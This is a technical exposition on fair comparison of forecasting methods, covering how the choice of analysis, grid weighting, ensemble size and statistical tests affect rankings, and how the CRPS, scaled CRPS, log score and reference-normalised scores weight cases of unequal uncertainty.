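No instrument measures the temperature everywhere on Earth, so global comparisons use an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines measurements with a short model forecast. ECMWF produces an operational analysis in real time. It also produces ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather that uses measurements taken up to several hours after the time it describes.

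An analysis has errors, and it matters whether a method shares them. If the true temperature is $t$, the analysis is $t + e$ and the forecast is $a$, then

$$\mathbb E(a - t - e)^2 = \mathbb E(a - t)^2 + \mathbb E(e^2) - 2\,\mathbb E[(a - t)\,e]$$

The term $\mathbb E(e^2)$ is the same for every method, so it cancels when methods are compared. The last term is zero only if the forecast error is uncorrelated with the analysis error. Suppose two methods both have a true MSE of 1 °C², and the analysis has an error variance of 0.25 °C². A method whose errors are uncorrelated with the analysis errors scores 1.25 °C². A method that started from the same analysis, and whose errors have a covariance of 0.2 °C² with the analysis errors, scores 0.85 °C².

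Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, found that the choice of analysis used as truth can change a ranking. They compared ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model (HRES), which starts from the operational analysis, with versions of two 2023 AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, that start from ERA5. The order was generally the same with either analysis as truth for sea-level pressure and wind speed, but it depended on the analysis for temperature near the ground.

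One recommendation is to compare models that start from the same analysis and to use that analysis as truth. If that is impossible, one can score every model against both analyses and be suspicious of any ranking that changes.

### The same area weights, grid and lead time

A global score averages over a grid of latitudes and longitudes, whose points are closer together near the poles. On a 1.5° grid, with 121 rows of 240 points, more than a third of the points lie within 30° of a pole, but only 13% of the Earth's surface does. Suppose method A has a CRPS of 1 °C in these polar regions and 2 °C elsewhere, while method B has 2 °C and 1.7 °C. If all points have equal weight, A has the lower average CRPS, at 1.65 °C compared with 1.80 °C for B. If points are weighted by area, B has the lower average, at 1.74 °C compared with 1.87 °C for A.

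A coarser grid normally lowers the score. Suppose a forecast on a 0.25° grid has one error shared across a whole neighbourhood and another that is independent at every point, each with variance 1 °C². Its MSE is 2 °C². Averaging forecast and truth over blocks of 6 by 6 points gives a 1.5° grid and an MSE of 1.03 °C², because the independent errors nearly average out. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore advise converting all forecasts to the coarsest grid among the models. They also point out that ERA5 contains invented values for pressure levels below the ground, such as in mountains, and that it seems unfair to judge a model on those.

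Lead time needs similar care, because a forecast can use information from after its nominal start. A one-day forecast that starts from ERA5 has indirectly used measurements from a few hours into that day, while ECMWF's own model, starting from the real-time analysis, has not. Brenowitz and colleagues left out lead times shorter than two days for a related reason. They scored HRES against a different analysis from the one it starts from, and at short lead times the difference between the two analyses is a large part of the error.

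### The same ensemble size and the same formula

Comparing ensembles of different sizes requires the fair CRPS or a correction to the MSE, so it is simplest to give every method the same number of members. Kossaifi and colleagues do this when they evaluate their AI model, using 56 members for 15-day forecasts and averaging over starting dates in 2020. Their scorecard lists the percentage improvement in the RMSE of the ensemble mean and in the CRPS, separately for each variable.

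Methods also have to be scored with the same CRPS formula. Brenowitz and colleagues used the fair version to compare published models and the plain version for an experiment on training, with nine members in both cases. For a perfect ensemble of nine, the plain score is 11% higher than the fair one, so scores in the two charts should not be compared directly.

Approximating the CRPS from a few quantiles causes a gap of similar size. Many forecasters publish only some quantiles, such as the nine deciles from 10% to 90%, and one can estimate the CRPS as twice their average quantile score. For an ideal normal forecast, the expected quantile score at level $\alpha$ is $\sigma$ times the standard normal density at that quantile. The average over the nine deciles is $0.309\sigma$, so the estimated CRPS is $0.617\sigma$. This is 9% above the exact value of $0.564\sigma$ because the estimate leaves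 out the levels below 10% and above 90%, where the loss is smallest. A forecaster scored this way would seem worse than an equally good one scored with the exact formula.

### Enough cases, and the Diebold–Mariano test

Even a perfectly matched comparison can go the wrong way by chance. Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test for this in 1995. It takes the difference between the two scores in each case, $d_i = S(F_{A,i}, y_i) - S(F_{B,i}, y_i)$, and asks whether the average difference $\bar d$ is further from zero than luck would explain:

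$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 / n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the differences. If the two methods have the same expected score, $t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution when $n$ is large, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A negative value favours A. The test works with any score, including the CRPS. If the temperature forecasts of 21.5 and 22 °C produced exactly the expected difference over 100 independent days, $t$ would be −0.75/0.224 = −3.35.

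Real score differences are seldom independent. Two-day forecasts issued on Monday and on Tuesday both miss whatever unforeseeable change happens on Wednesday, so their errors are related. For ideal forecasts $h$ steps ahead, this overlap extends over $h - 1$ steps, and the usual variance estimate adds the covariances over that range:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_k$$

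where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. If neighbouring days in the example have a correlation of 0.5 and the forecasts are for two days ahead, $\hat\sigma^2$ doubles from 5 to 10 and $t$ shrinks to −2.37.

Small samples need a further correction. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold suggested in 1997 multiplying $t$ by a factor, which the software company Aptech documents as

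$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution instead of the normal one. The factor is 0.985 for 100 cases and two steps, but 0.81 for 60 monthly forecasts made a year ahead. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares machine learning with older statistical models on Canadian unemployment and inflation, applies the correction because it has few test cases, particularly at the twelve-month horizon.

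The variance estimate is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead when there are few cases, and then $t$ doesn't exist (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017, *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*). An alternative estimate gives less weight to covariances between cases further apart and cannot be negative. According to Lerch and colleagues, it tends to be larger, which makes the test more cautious.

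Tests of equal accuracy have the worst problems when one of the methods is very simple. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) studies score differences that stay high or low for long periods. If inflation is far above 2% for two years, a constant forecast of 2% is too low every month, and those 24 months provide little more information than one long episode. Coroneo and Iacone compared a standard statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant 2% and with a moving average, and the test did not detect that the simple forecasts were worse at short horizons. It can therefore be harder to show that a good method beats a poor one than that it beats one nearly as good. If the dependence is stronger still, the test starts to find differences that don't exist. Coroneo and Iacone suggest checking the score differences for persistence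 before running the test.

A significant result concerns only the average difference under one score, and the same two methods may rank in the opposite order under another. The difference may also be small: with 10,000 independent days, an advantage of 0.05 °C² in the airport example would give a $t$ of 2.2. A significant result also doesn't show that the better method will remain better. If A was better in the first half of the period and B in the second, the average over the whole period doesn't show the change. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that such changes also inflate the variance estimate, so the test can miss a real difference in the average.

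Running many tests produces some significant results by chance. Testing each of 29,040 grid points at the 5% level would produce about 1,450 significant results even if the two methods were equally good everywhere. A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good, because the sample may be too small.

### Single-value forecasts and their targets

A comparison that meets every condition so far can still be unfair to a method that gives one number, if nobody said which number it should give. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a documentation page from scoringrules, pairs squared error with the mean, absolute error with the median, and the quantile score with a quantile. The median minimizes expected absolute error because raising a forecast by a small amount adds that amount to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts it for every outcome above it. The expected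 error therefore stops falling when half the probability lies on each side.

The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are the same, but for rainfall or prices they can differ greatly. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. A statistician who knows the process forecasts the true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

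| Forecaster | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. The statistician has all the necessary information but reports the mean instead of the median, which is only 0.455 times as large in this process. Reporting the median lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

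Gneiting concludes that organisers must either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score that matches it. This is easy for an ensemble, since one can take its mean for the MSE and its median for the absolute error. It is harder for a single run of a physical weather model, which is meant to look like real weather and so is neither the mean nor the median. AI models trained to minimise squared error drift towards the mean, which gives them an advantage on RMSE unrelated to how well they represent the atmosphere.

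### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues make single-run models comparable by turning each one into a lagged ensemble, a set of runs that started at different times but forecast the same moment. The nine members are runs started at 12-hour intervals from two days before to two days after the nominal start, so a "five-day" forecast contains runs with lead times from three to seven days. Four of the members start after the nominal start, so the method can't be used for real forecasting, but it works for judging old forecasts. It also saves storage because it needs only an archive of single runs. In their setup, one ensemble member for one variable takes up about 70 gigabytes, and a 50-member ensemble takes up terabytes.

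One study tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on forecasts from January to October 2018. GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for single runs, and its advantage grew with lead time. When lagged ensembles of the three were scored by CRPS, they were almost tied, and Pangu-Weather was ahead at many lead times for 500 hPa height.

GraphCast's training probably explains the change. Its developers trained it to minimise squared error over forecasts of up to three days, which teaches a model to leave out whatever it cannot predict. Its runs are therefore too similar, which makes the ensemble too narrow. Brenowitz and colleagues checked this with another AI model, trained on sequences of 1 to 11 six-hour steps. Longer sequences lowered the single-run RMSE a lot and the CRPS much less, and they sharply reduced the ensemble's spread.

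Lagged ensembles give optimistic scores. Those built from ECMWF's model had a lower average CRPS than ECMWF's real ensemble because some members had shorter lead times. The fair CRPS also assumes that members are interchangeable, but a three-day run and a seven-day run are not. This matters less for ranking models, since every model gets the same treatment, but a working ensemble would not achieve the same scores.

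### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues avoid mixing lead times. Their measure, the potential CRPS, turns each single forecast into a distribution with the help of the observations, in two steps:

1. For each method, find the predictive distributions that give the lowest average CRPS on the test cases, under one restriction: a case with a higher forecast may not get a lower value at any quantile than a case with a lower forecast.
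2. Take the average CRPS of those distributions.

Suppose a method forecasts 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C on four days and the observations are 17, 21, 19 and 25 °C. The forecast rises from the second day to the third but the observation falls, so these two days have to share a distribution, with 19 and 21 °C equally likely. Each of the other two days gets a distribution that puts all its probability on that day's observation. The CRPS is 0.5 °C on each of the middle days and 0 on the others, so the potential CRPS is 0.25 °C. A method that was 5 °C warmer every day would also get 0.25 °C, because only the order of the forecasts matters. A method that gave the same number every day would get 1.625 °C, the score of a single distribution made from the four observations, and no method can do worse. Four cases are far too few in practice, as the two certain forecasts show. Gneiting and colleagues use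 about 730 at each grid point.

The measure removes the problem of the unstated target. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, four methods had the same information but could each report a different number.

| Number reported | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile score, 90% level | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the weather, unconverted | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
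| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each ordinary score prefers the method that happened to report the matching number, while the potential CRPS is the same for all four.

Gneiting and colleagues then compared the potential CRPS of 2020 forecasts of sea-level pressure, near-surface temperature and wind speed, made one to ten days ahead. This time the AI models started from the same operational analysis as HRES, and that analysis also served as truth. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for every variable at every lead time. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than HRES on pressure and wind but worse on temperature. To test whether the differences were significant, the team divided the series of score differences into blocks, gave each block a random sign, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as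 large as the real one. Each block was as long as the lead time, to keep related errors together.

The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble at each grid point, with correlations near 1. It was slightly too low for forecasts one day ahead and too high for seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that two errors roughly cancel. Fitting the distributions to the same observations used to score them lowers the potential CRPS, but a single run lacks some of the ensemble's information about the coming weather, which raises it. If they are right, the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two errors happen to be similar in size, and it might not hold for another model or a much shorter test period.

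GraphCast has a clear lead under this measure but nearly ties under lagged ensembles. The variables and years differ, but the measures also reward different things. Suppose the outcome is $\mu$ plus noise, each with a variance of 1. A smoothed model that reports $\mu$ has a potential CRPS of 0.564 over many cases. A perfectly realistic model reports $\mu$ plus independent noise with the same variance. Given that single run, the outcome has a variance of 1.5, and the potential CRPS is 0.691, which is 22% worse. A large ensemble of runs from the realistic model would have the ideal score of 0.564, while an ensemble from the smoothed model would score 0.798 because all its runs equal $\mu$. The potential CRPS is the better guide for someone who will only have a single run, and the lagged ensemble is better for someone choosing a model to build an ensemble from.

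Like the ordinary CRPS, both measures leave out how values for different days or variables fit together. The potential CRPS is also meant only for single-value forecasts. A method that issues a full distribution can be scored with the ordinary CRPS, which also counts the bias and wrong spread that the potential CRPS corrects.

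## Averages over cases with unequal uncertainty

Differences in scale can distort a comparison between two methods even when both forecast the same variable on the same days and in the same unit. This happens because some days are harder to forecast than others, and the score is averaged over all of them. Bolin and Wallin show that the CRPS and the MSE give more weight to the more uncertain cases, so a method can rank first by doing well on those and badly on the rest.

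### The same mistake at two spreads

Their first example has two normally distributed outcomes, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Suppose a forecaster states both spreads correctly but puts each mean half a standard deviation too high. The two mistakes are equally large relative to the uncertainty. The table shows how much each mistake raises the expected score above that of a perfect forecast.

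| Standard deviation | Error in the mean | Cost in CRPS | Cost in MSE | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0070 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The second mistake raises CRPS by ten times as much as the first and MSE by a hundred times as much, but it raises the log score by the same amount. For a normal forecast, the log score is $z^2/2 + \log\sigma$ plus a constant, where $z$ is the outcome's distance from the forecast mean divided by the stated standard deviation $\sigma$. The mistake changes $z$ by the same amount in both cases, and $\log\sigma$ cancels when we subtract the score of the perfect forecast.

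This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A is perfect in the calm case but puts the mean 0.2 standard deviations too high in the uncertain one, while method B is perfect in the uncertain case but puts the mean 0.6 standard deviations too high in the calm one. B's error is three times as large relative to the spread, but its total CRPS penalty is smaller, at 0.0100 compared with 0.0113 for A. The log score favors A, with a penalty of 0.02 compared with 0.18 for B.

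Propriety doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that a perfect method has the best expected average. The weighting matters when every method is imperfect or there are few cases, and in practice both are usually true.

Bolin and Wallin also describe a common check in spatial statistics, which leaves out one measuring station at a time and predicts its value from the others. Stations without close neighbours have the widest predictive distributions, so the average CRPS depends mostly on them and much less on places with plenty of data.

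### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small mistake, measured relative to the true spread, costs the same whatever that spread is. To write this down, let $Q_{\mu,\sigma}$ be the distribution of $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a random variable with a fixed distribution. The forecaster gets the shape right but misses the location by $t\sigma r_1$ and the spread by $t\sigma r_2$. Here $t$ is the size of the mistake, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ say how it divides between location and spread. For the usual smooth proper scores,

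$$S(Q_{\mu + t\sigma r_1,\;\sigma + t\sigma r_2},\, Q_{\mu,\sigma}) - S(Q_{\mu,\sigma},\, Q_{\mu,\sigma}) = s(\mu, \sigma, r)\,t^2 + o(t^2)$$

where $o(t^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible as $t$ shrinks. There is no term in $t$ alone because the expected score has its minimum at the true distribution. The score is locally scale invariant if $s$ is the same for every $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For normal distributions,

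$$s_{\log} = \frac{r_1^2}{2} + r_2^2, \qquad s_{\mathrm{CRPS}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\left(\frac{r_1^2}{2} + \frac{r_2^2}{4}\right), \qquad s_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sigma^2 r_1^2$$

Only the log score is free of $\sigma$.

Bolin and Wallin reject the stronger condition that a score stay exactly the same whenever the forecast and the outcome are shifted and stretched in the same way, because such a score would have to ignore sharpness. No strictly proper score can meet this condition, as the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. In it, one forecaster knows the mean $\mu$ on each occasion and another relies on climatology. Under a fully invariant score, every perfect normal forecast has the same expected score $c$, however wide it is, so the forecaster who knows $\mu$ has an expected score of $c$ on every occasion. Climatology, with mean 0 and variance 2, describes the long run of outcomes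 perfectly, so its long-run average is also $c$. But climatology is the wrong distribution on each occasion, so a strictly proper score must give it an expected score above $c$ every time, which contradicts a long-run average of $c$.

### Deriving the scaled CRPS

The log score needs a probability density, which an ensemble doesn't have. Bolin and Wallin wanted a locally scale invariant score that can be computed from the ensemble members alone.

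One might start by dividing the CRPS by the value that the forecaster expects to get, $S(F, F)$, which for the CRPS is half the average distance between two draws. At the airport, the honest ensemble of 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C expects 1.25 °C and on average gets 1.25 °C, a ratio of 1. The stretched ensemble of 15, 19, 23 and 27 °C gets 1.75 °C on average but expects 2.5 °C, a ratio of 0.7. Dividing the squared error by the stated variance had the same flaw, and adding a logarithm is again the remedy:

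$$S^*(F, y) = \frac{S(F, y)}{S(F, F)} + \log S(F, F)$$

The new score is proper for any proper score $S$ that is always positive, and the proof takes two steps. If the outcomes follow $G$, propriety of $S$ means that the expected value of $S(F, y)$ is at least $S(G, G)$. So

$$\mathbb E\,S^*(F, Y) \;\ge\; \frac{S(G, G)}{S(F, F)} + \log S(F, F) \;\ge\; 1 + \log S(G, G)$$

The second inequality holds because $c/x + \log x$ is smallest at $x = c$, where it equals $1 + \log c$. The right-hand side is an honest forecaster's expected score. If $S$ is strictly proper, so is $S^*$.

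Applying this to the CRPS, halving the result and adding a constant gives the scaled CRPS:

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{\mathbb E|X - y|}{\mathbb E|X - X'|} + \frac12 \log \mathbb E|X - X'|$$

For an observation of 22 °C, the score is 2/2.5 + 0.46 = 1.26 for the honest ensemble and 4/5 + 0.80 = 1.60 for the stretched one. The honest ensemble also has the better expected score, 1.46 against 1.65. Using squared distances in the same formula gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score, apart from constants.

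The first term measures the distance to the observation in units of the stated spread, so it penalizes a large miss less when the stated spread is large. The second term penalizes the spread itself. Doubling the spread adds 0.35 whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.2 °C or from 10 to 20 °C. If the forecast and the outcome both stretch by a factor $c$, the first term stays the same and the second rises by $\tfrac12\log c$ for every forecast, so the differences between forecasts' scores don't change, whether the mistakes are large or small. In the example with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the misplaced mean raises the score by 0.062 in both cases.

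Bolin and Wallin's general construction allows compromises that replace the logarithm with another function, such as a square root. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) finds that a root score depends on scale, but less than the CRPS does. Its penalties grow with $\sqrt\sigma$, so a spread ten times as large makes the penalty about three times as large for the same mistake relative to the spread.

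Switching to the scaled CRPS changes more than the weight of the cases. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS penalises over-confidence less than over-caution by the same factor for any shape of distribution, not just the normal one. For normal distributions the log score does the opposite, and so does the scaled CRPS:

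| Stated standard deviation | Cost in CRPS | Cost in scaled CRPS | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value of 1 | 0.046 | 0.235 | 0.807 |
| Twice the true value of 1 | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.318 |

Buchweitz and colleagues found that COVID-19 forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS. One forecaster ranked second under the CRPS and sixth under the log score. Replacing the CRPS with the scaled version to give more weight to cases with low uncertainty will probably also raise the rank of forecasters with wide distributions.

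The scaled CRPS also divides by the forecast's spread. A single-valued forecast has no spread, so the scaled CRPS, unlike the CRPS, can't compare single forecasts with ensembles. The same problem can occur with an ensemble on a dry day in the desert, when every member is 0 mm. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the average distance inside the logarithm and adjusting the first term to match. This keeps the score proper but makes it depend on the choice of constant.

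In machine learning, "scaled CRPS" or sCRPS often means a different score, the sum of the CRPS over all cases divided by the sum of the absolute observations, as in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026). Every case has the same divisor, so the uncertain cases dominate this score just as they dominate the plain CRPS.

### Two models and two observations

In Bolin and Wallin's second example, the three scores disagree. Two models forecast two variables with normal distributions. For the first variable, both models have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2. For the second variable, model 1 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and model 2 has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The observations are 0 for the first variable and 0.5 for the second.

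| Score | Model 1: first, second | Model 1: average | Model 2: first, second | Model 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.002, 4.05 | 2.02 | 0.02, 3.92 | 1.97 |
| Log score | −3.69, 16.5 | 6.42 | −1.38, 14.15 | 6.38 |
| Scaled CRPS | −1.53, 4.93 | 1.70 | −0.38, 4.57 | 2.09 |

Model 1's forecast for the first variable was correct and much sharper than model 2's, and both models missed the second variable badly. Model 2 still has the better average CRPS and log score, and model 1 does better only on the scaled CRPS.

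The reasons differ between the two scores. Under the CRPS, model 1's forecast for the first variable is ten times better, but because that variable's scale is small, the advantage is only 0.02, while model 2's advantage on the second variable is 0.13. Scale doesn't explain the log score's result, because the log score is locally scale invariant. It squares the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and the second observation is more than five standard deviations from both models' means, so a slightly wider forecast scores much better.

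The example is rather weak evidence for preferring the scaled CRPS. If the second observation had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the log score would have favoured model 1 as well. An observation that far out also suggests that both models are wrong about the second variable, in which case it's not obvious that anyone should choose between them.

Bolin and Wallin call a score robust if it stays bounded however far the observation lies from the forecast. None of the log score, the CRPS and the scaled CRPS is robust. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance, and both versions of the CRPS grow in proportion to it. Capping every distance at a fixed limit makes both versions of the CRPS robust but brings back dependence on scale, because a cap of 5 °C may apply often on stormy days and never on calm ones. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, reports Bolin and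 Wallin's conjecture that no score can be both robust and locally scale invariant.

### Simulated volatility and Stockholm streets

More cases give a better test. Bolin and Wallin simulated a series whose volatility drifts up and down, as that of share prices does:

$$X_t = 0.95\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = \eta_t\, e^{X_t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent normal shocks with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The competing models are all given $X_t$, which a real forecaster would not have, and differ only in the standard deviation they use for $\eta_t$. One uses the correct value of 1, one uses $1 + \Delta$ and one uses $1 - \Delta$. Bolin and Wallin drew 500 series of 600 observations each and counted how often the correct model had the best average score, for values of $\Delta$ up to 0.5. The correct model came out best about equally often under the log score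 and the scaled CRPS, and considerably less often under the CRPS.

The CRPS probably needs a much longer series to favor the correct model because it gives volatile days more weight. In each case, the difference in CRPS between two of these models is a random number multiplied by the spread $e^{X_t}$. Over a long run, $X_t$ has a variance of 0.25/(1 − 0.95²) = 2.56, and the unequal weights multiply the effective number of cases by $e^{-2.56}$, or about 0.077. The 600 observations are therefore worth about 46 equally weighted ones. Under the scaled CRPS, the spread drops out of the difference and all 600 count equally. The CRPS is a proper score, so it would still favor the correct model given enough data.

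The result was similar for a simulated map with 100 or 200 measuring points, where the models differed in how quickly the correlation between places fades with distance. With a large random error in one measurement, every score led to the wrong model more often, but the capped versions were affected least.

One example uses pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm. A regression model predicts each count from features such as nearby schools, shops and public transport. The model's variance is $\mu + \mu^2/s$, where $\mu$ is the expected count and $s$ is a constant, so on busy streets the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to $\mu$. Removing about 20 of the streets with the highest expected counts, about 9% of the data, halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less.

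So a researcher who compared two models of pedestrian traffic by CRPS would mostly be comparing them on a few busy streets. But Bolin and Wallin fitted only one model here, and the data don't show that the CRPS would have led anyone to choose the wrong model.

### Two hundred points on a stock index

Prices are an especially clear example because their level changes over the years. Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, compared 15 ways of forecasting the IBEX 35, the main Spanish share index, over 254 months from 1995 to 2016. The futures prices in their data range from 1,882 points in October 1992 to 15,945.5 in December 2007. A CRPS of 200 points is 10.6% of the lowest price and 1.3% of the highest, so an average in points would depend mainly on the years when the index was high.

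Crisóstomo and Couso therefore scored returns instead of points, which amounts to dividing each month's CRPS by the price on the day of the forecast. Forecasters can't influence that price, so the division gives them no reason to misreport. Dividing by the price removes the effect of the price level but not of volatility. Returns vary more in a crisis than in a quiet year, so turbulent months still count for more.

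Their printed formula also takes the square root of each month's CRPS before averaging, which would make the score improper. Suppose the index will rise by 5% with a probability of 60% and otherwise fall by 5%. If a forecaster gives the rise a probability $p$, the root of the CRPS is proportional to $1 - p$ if the index rises and to $p$ if it falls. Leaving out the constant factor, the expected score is 0.48 for an honest report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report that the rise is certain, and lower scores are better. The root may be only a misprint. Without it, their benchmark method's average score of 3.7% is what an ideal normal forecast would get if monthly returns had a standard deviation of 6.6%, which is plausible for a share index. With the root, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.27%.

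### Extreme values

The threshold-weighted CRPS has the same problem as the plain CRPS. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) applies the scaling to it and shows that the resulting score is scale invariant in a weaker sense, for outcomes that exceed the threshold.

One test compared the weighted CRPS with its scaled version on simulated yearly maximum water levels for two of the Great Lakes, with a scale parameter of 0.395 m for Michigan-Huron and 0.175 m for Superior. Model A used the correct scale for Michigan-Huron and 1.5 times the correct scale for Superior, and model B did the reverse. The models make the same relative mistake, so each should score better about half the time. Over 1,000 simulated pairs of 100-year series, the weighted CRPS strongly favoured model A, while the scaled version came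 close to an even split. The scaled version moved away from an even split only at high thresholds, because the distributions of the two lakes' maxima also differ in shape.

With real data, the choice of score sometimes mattered. For yearly maximum rainfall in the northeastern United States, the scores led to much the same conclusion about the models. For fine dust at 24 stations in Piedmont, Italy, they didn't. With a threshold of 30 µg/m³, one model had a slightly better weighted CRPS (0.159 against 0.160) but a much worse scaled score (1.17 against 0.50). Because nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, this result shows only that the scores disagree.

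### When the larger cases should count for more

Whether relative mistakes should be weighted equally depends on the harm they do. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue for equal weight for extreme rainfall because drains and bridges in each region have adapted to the local weather. An unexpected 50 mm can do as much harm in a dry region as an unexpected 150 mm does in a wet one. But for an electricity company that pays for every megawatt-hour it failed to foresee, a large miss costs more than a small one, however uncertain the day was, and the CRPS reflects that.

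Bolin and Wallin give their own counterexample, in which the variable is the number of people with a disease in each county. Suppose one person in a thousand falls ill, so a county of a million people expects 1,000 cases and a county of 10,000 expects 10. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events, the standard deviations are about 32 and 3. A forecast that is one standard deviation too low therefore underestimates the number of patients by about 32 in the large county and 3 in the small one. The scaled CRPS treats these errors as equal, but the larger shortfall would matter more to a health ministry that has to provide hospital beds.

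Bolin and Wallin say that local scale invariance would remove the weighting by population here. This is true of mistakes measured in standard deviations, but not of a mistake in the disease rate. If a forecaster puts the rate 5% too high everywhere, the error is 50 patients, or 1.6 standard deviations, in the large county and half a patient, or 0.16 standard deviations, in the small one. For small mistakes, the penalty in log score or scaled CRPS grows roughly with the square of the number of standard deviations, so the large county counts about 100 times as much, in proportion to its population. Under the CRPS it counts up to 1,000 times as much, and under the MSE 10,000 times. For an error of this kind, the scaled CRPS therefore gives each inhabitant about the same weight, unlike the CRPS and the MSE.

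## Dividing scores by a reference

The scaled CRPS divides by the spread the forecaster states, so it needs a logarithmic term to stay proper. Most people who want a unitless score divide instead by a number the forecaster doesn't control, such as the variable's past standard deviation or the score of a simple baseline forecast. The units cancel, so a CRPS in °C and a CRPS in hPa both become plain numbers. But the same number can come from a perfect forecast of one variable and a poor forecast of another.

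The denominator must have the same unit as the score, so that the ratio has no unit. The CRPS is therefore divided by the standard deviation, and the MSE by the variance. In the city whose temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, an MSE of 5 °C² divided by the variance of 25 °C² is 0.2. Dividing it by the standard deviation instead gives 1 °C, which still has a unit.

### When division keeps a score proper

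Dividing by a positive constant $c$ preserves propriety, because the defining inequality still holds:

$$\frac{S(G, G)}{c} \le \frac{S(F, G)}{c}$$

The constant can differ from case to case, as long as it is known before the outcome and the forecaster can't influence it. Crisóstomo and Couso divided each month's CRPS by the share price, which meets both conditions.

Dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcome can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a river will carry either 100 or 300 m³/s tomorrow, with equal probability, and the organisers divide each CRPS by the observed flow. An honest forecaster has a CRPS of 50 m³/s either way, so the scaled score is 0.50 or 0.17, and 0.33 on average. A forecaster who puts 75% on the low flow has a CRPS of 12.5 or 112.5 m³/s. The scaled scores are 0.125 and 0.375, which average 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the misreported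 forecast beats the honest one on average.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the observation, has the same flaw, and it becomes very large when an observation is close to zero. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports it only for variables that stay away from zero. The benchmark tests forecasting models on data that did not exist when they made their forecasts, from Bitcoin prices to wave heights.

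### The past standard deviation

Dividing the CRPS by the variable's past standard deviation removes the unit and the effect of the variable's typical spread. If the long-run distribution is normal and stable, climatology has an expected CRPS of 0.56 standard deviations for every variable.

*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this denominator. It tests tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that predict one column of a table from the others, on 81 datasets with numerical targets. It ranks the models within each dataset by plain CRPS. For comparisons across datasets, it divides the CRPS by the standard deviation of the training data. Because this standard deviation is computed before any model is fitted, the division keeps the score proper and can't change the order of the models on any one split into training and test data.

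The scaled scores still vary much more between datasets than between good models. TabPFNv3.5, the best model by this measure, had a median scaled CRPS of 0.134, and the middle half of its scores ran from 0.088 to 0.299. The medians of all seven foundation models with predictive distributions lay between 0.134 and 0.152. BART, an older method based on decision trees, had a much worse median of 0.195, but it scored 0.132 or less on a quarter of the datasets. Someone who compared BART on those datasets with TabPFNv3.5 on a typical one would wrongly conclude that BART was better. Zhao and colleagues also split the variation in scores by source and found that, among foundation models, most of it came from the datasets.

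We would expect this if some variables are harder to predict than others. The harbour's water level has a standard deviation of 1.5 m and a best possible CRPS of 0.06 m, so a perfect forecaster gets a scaled score of 0.06/1.5 = 0.04. A perfect forecaster for the lake gets 0.56.
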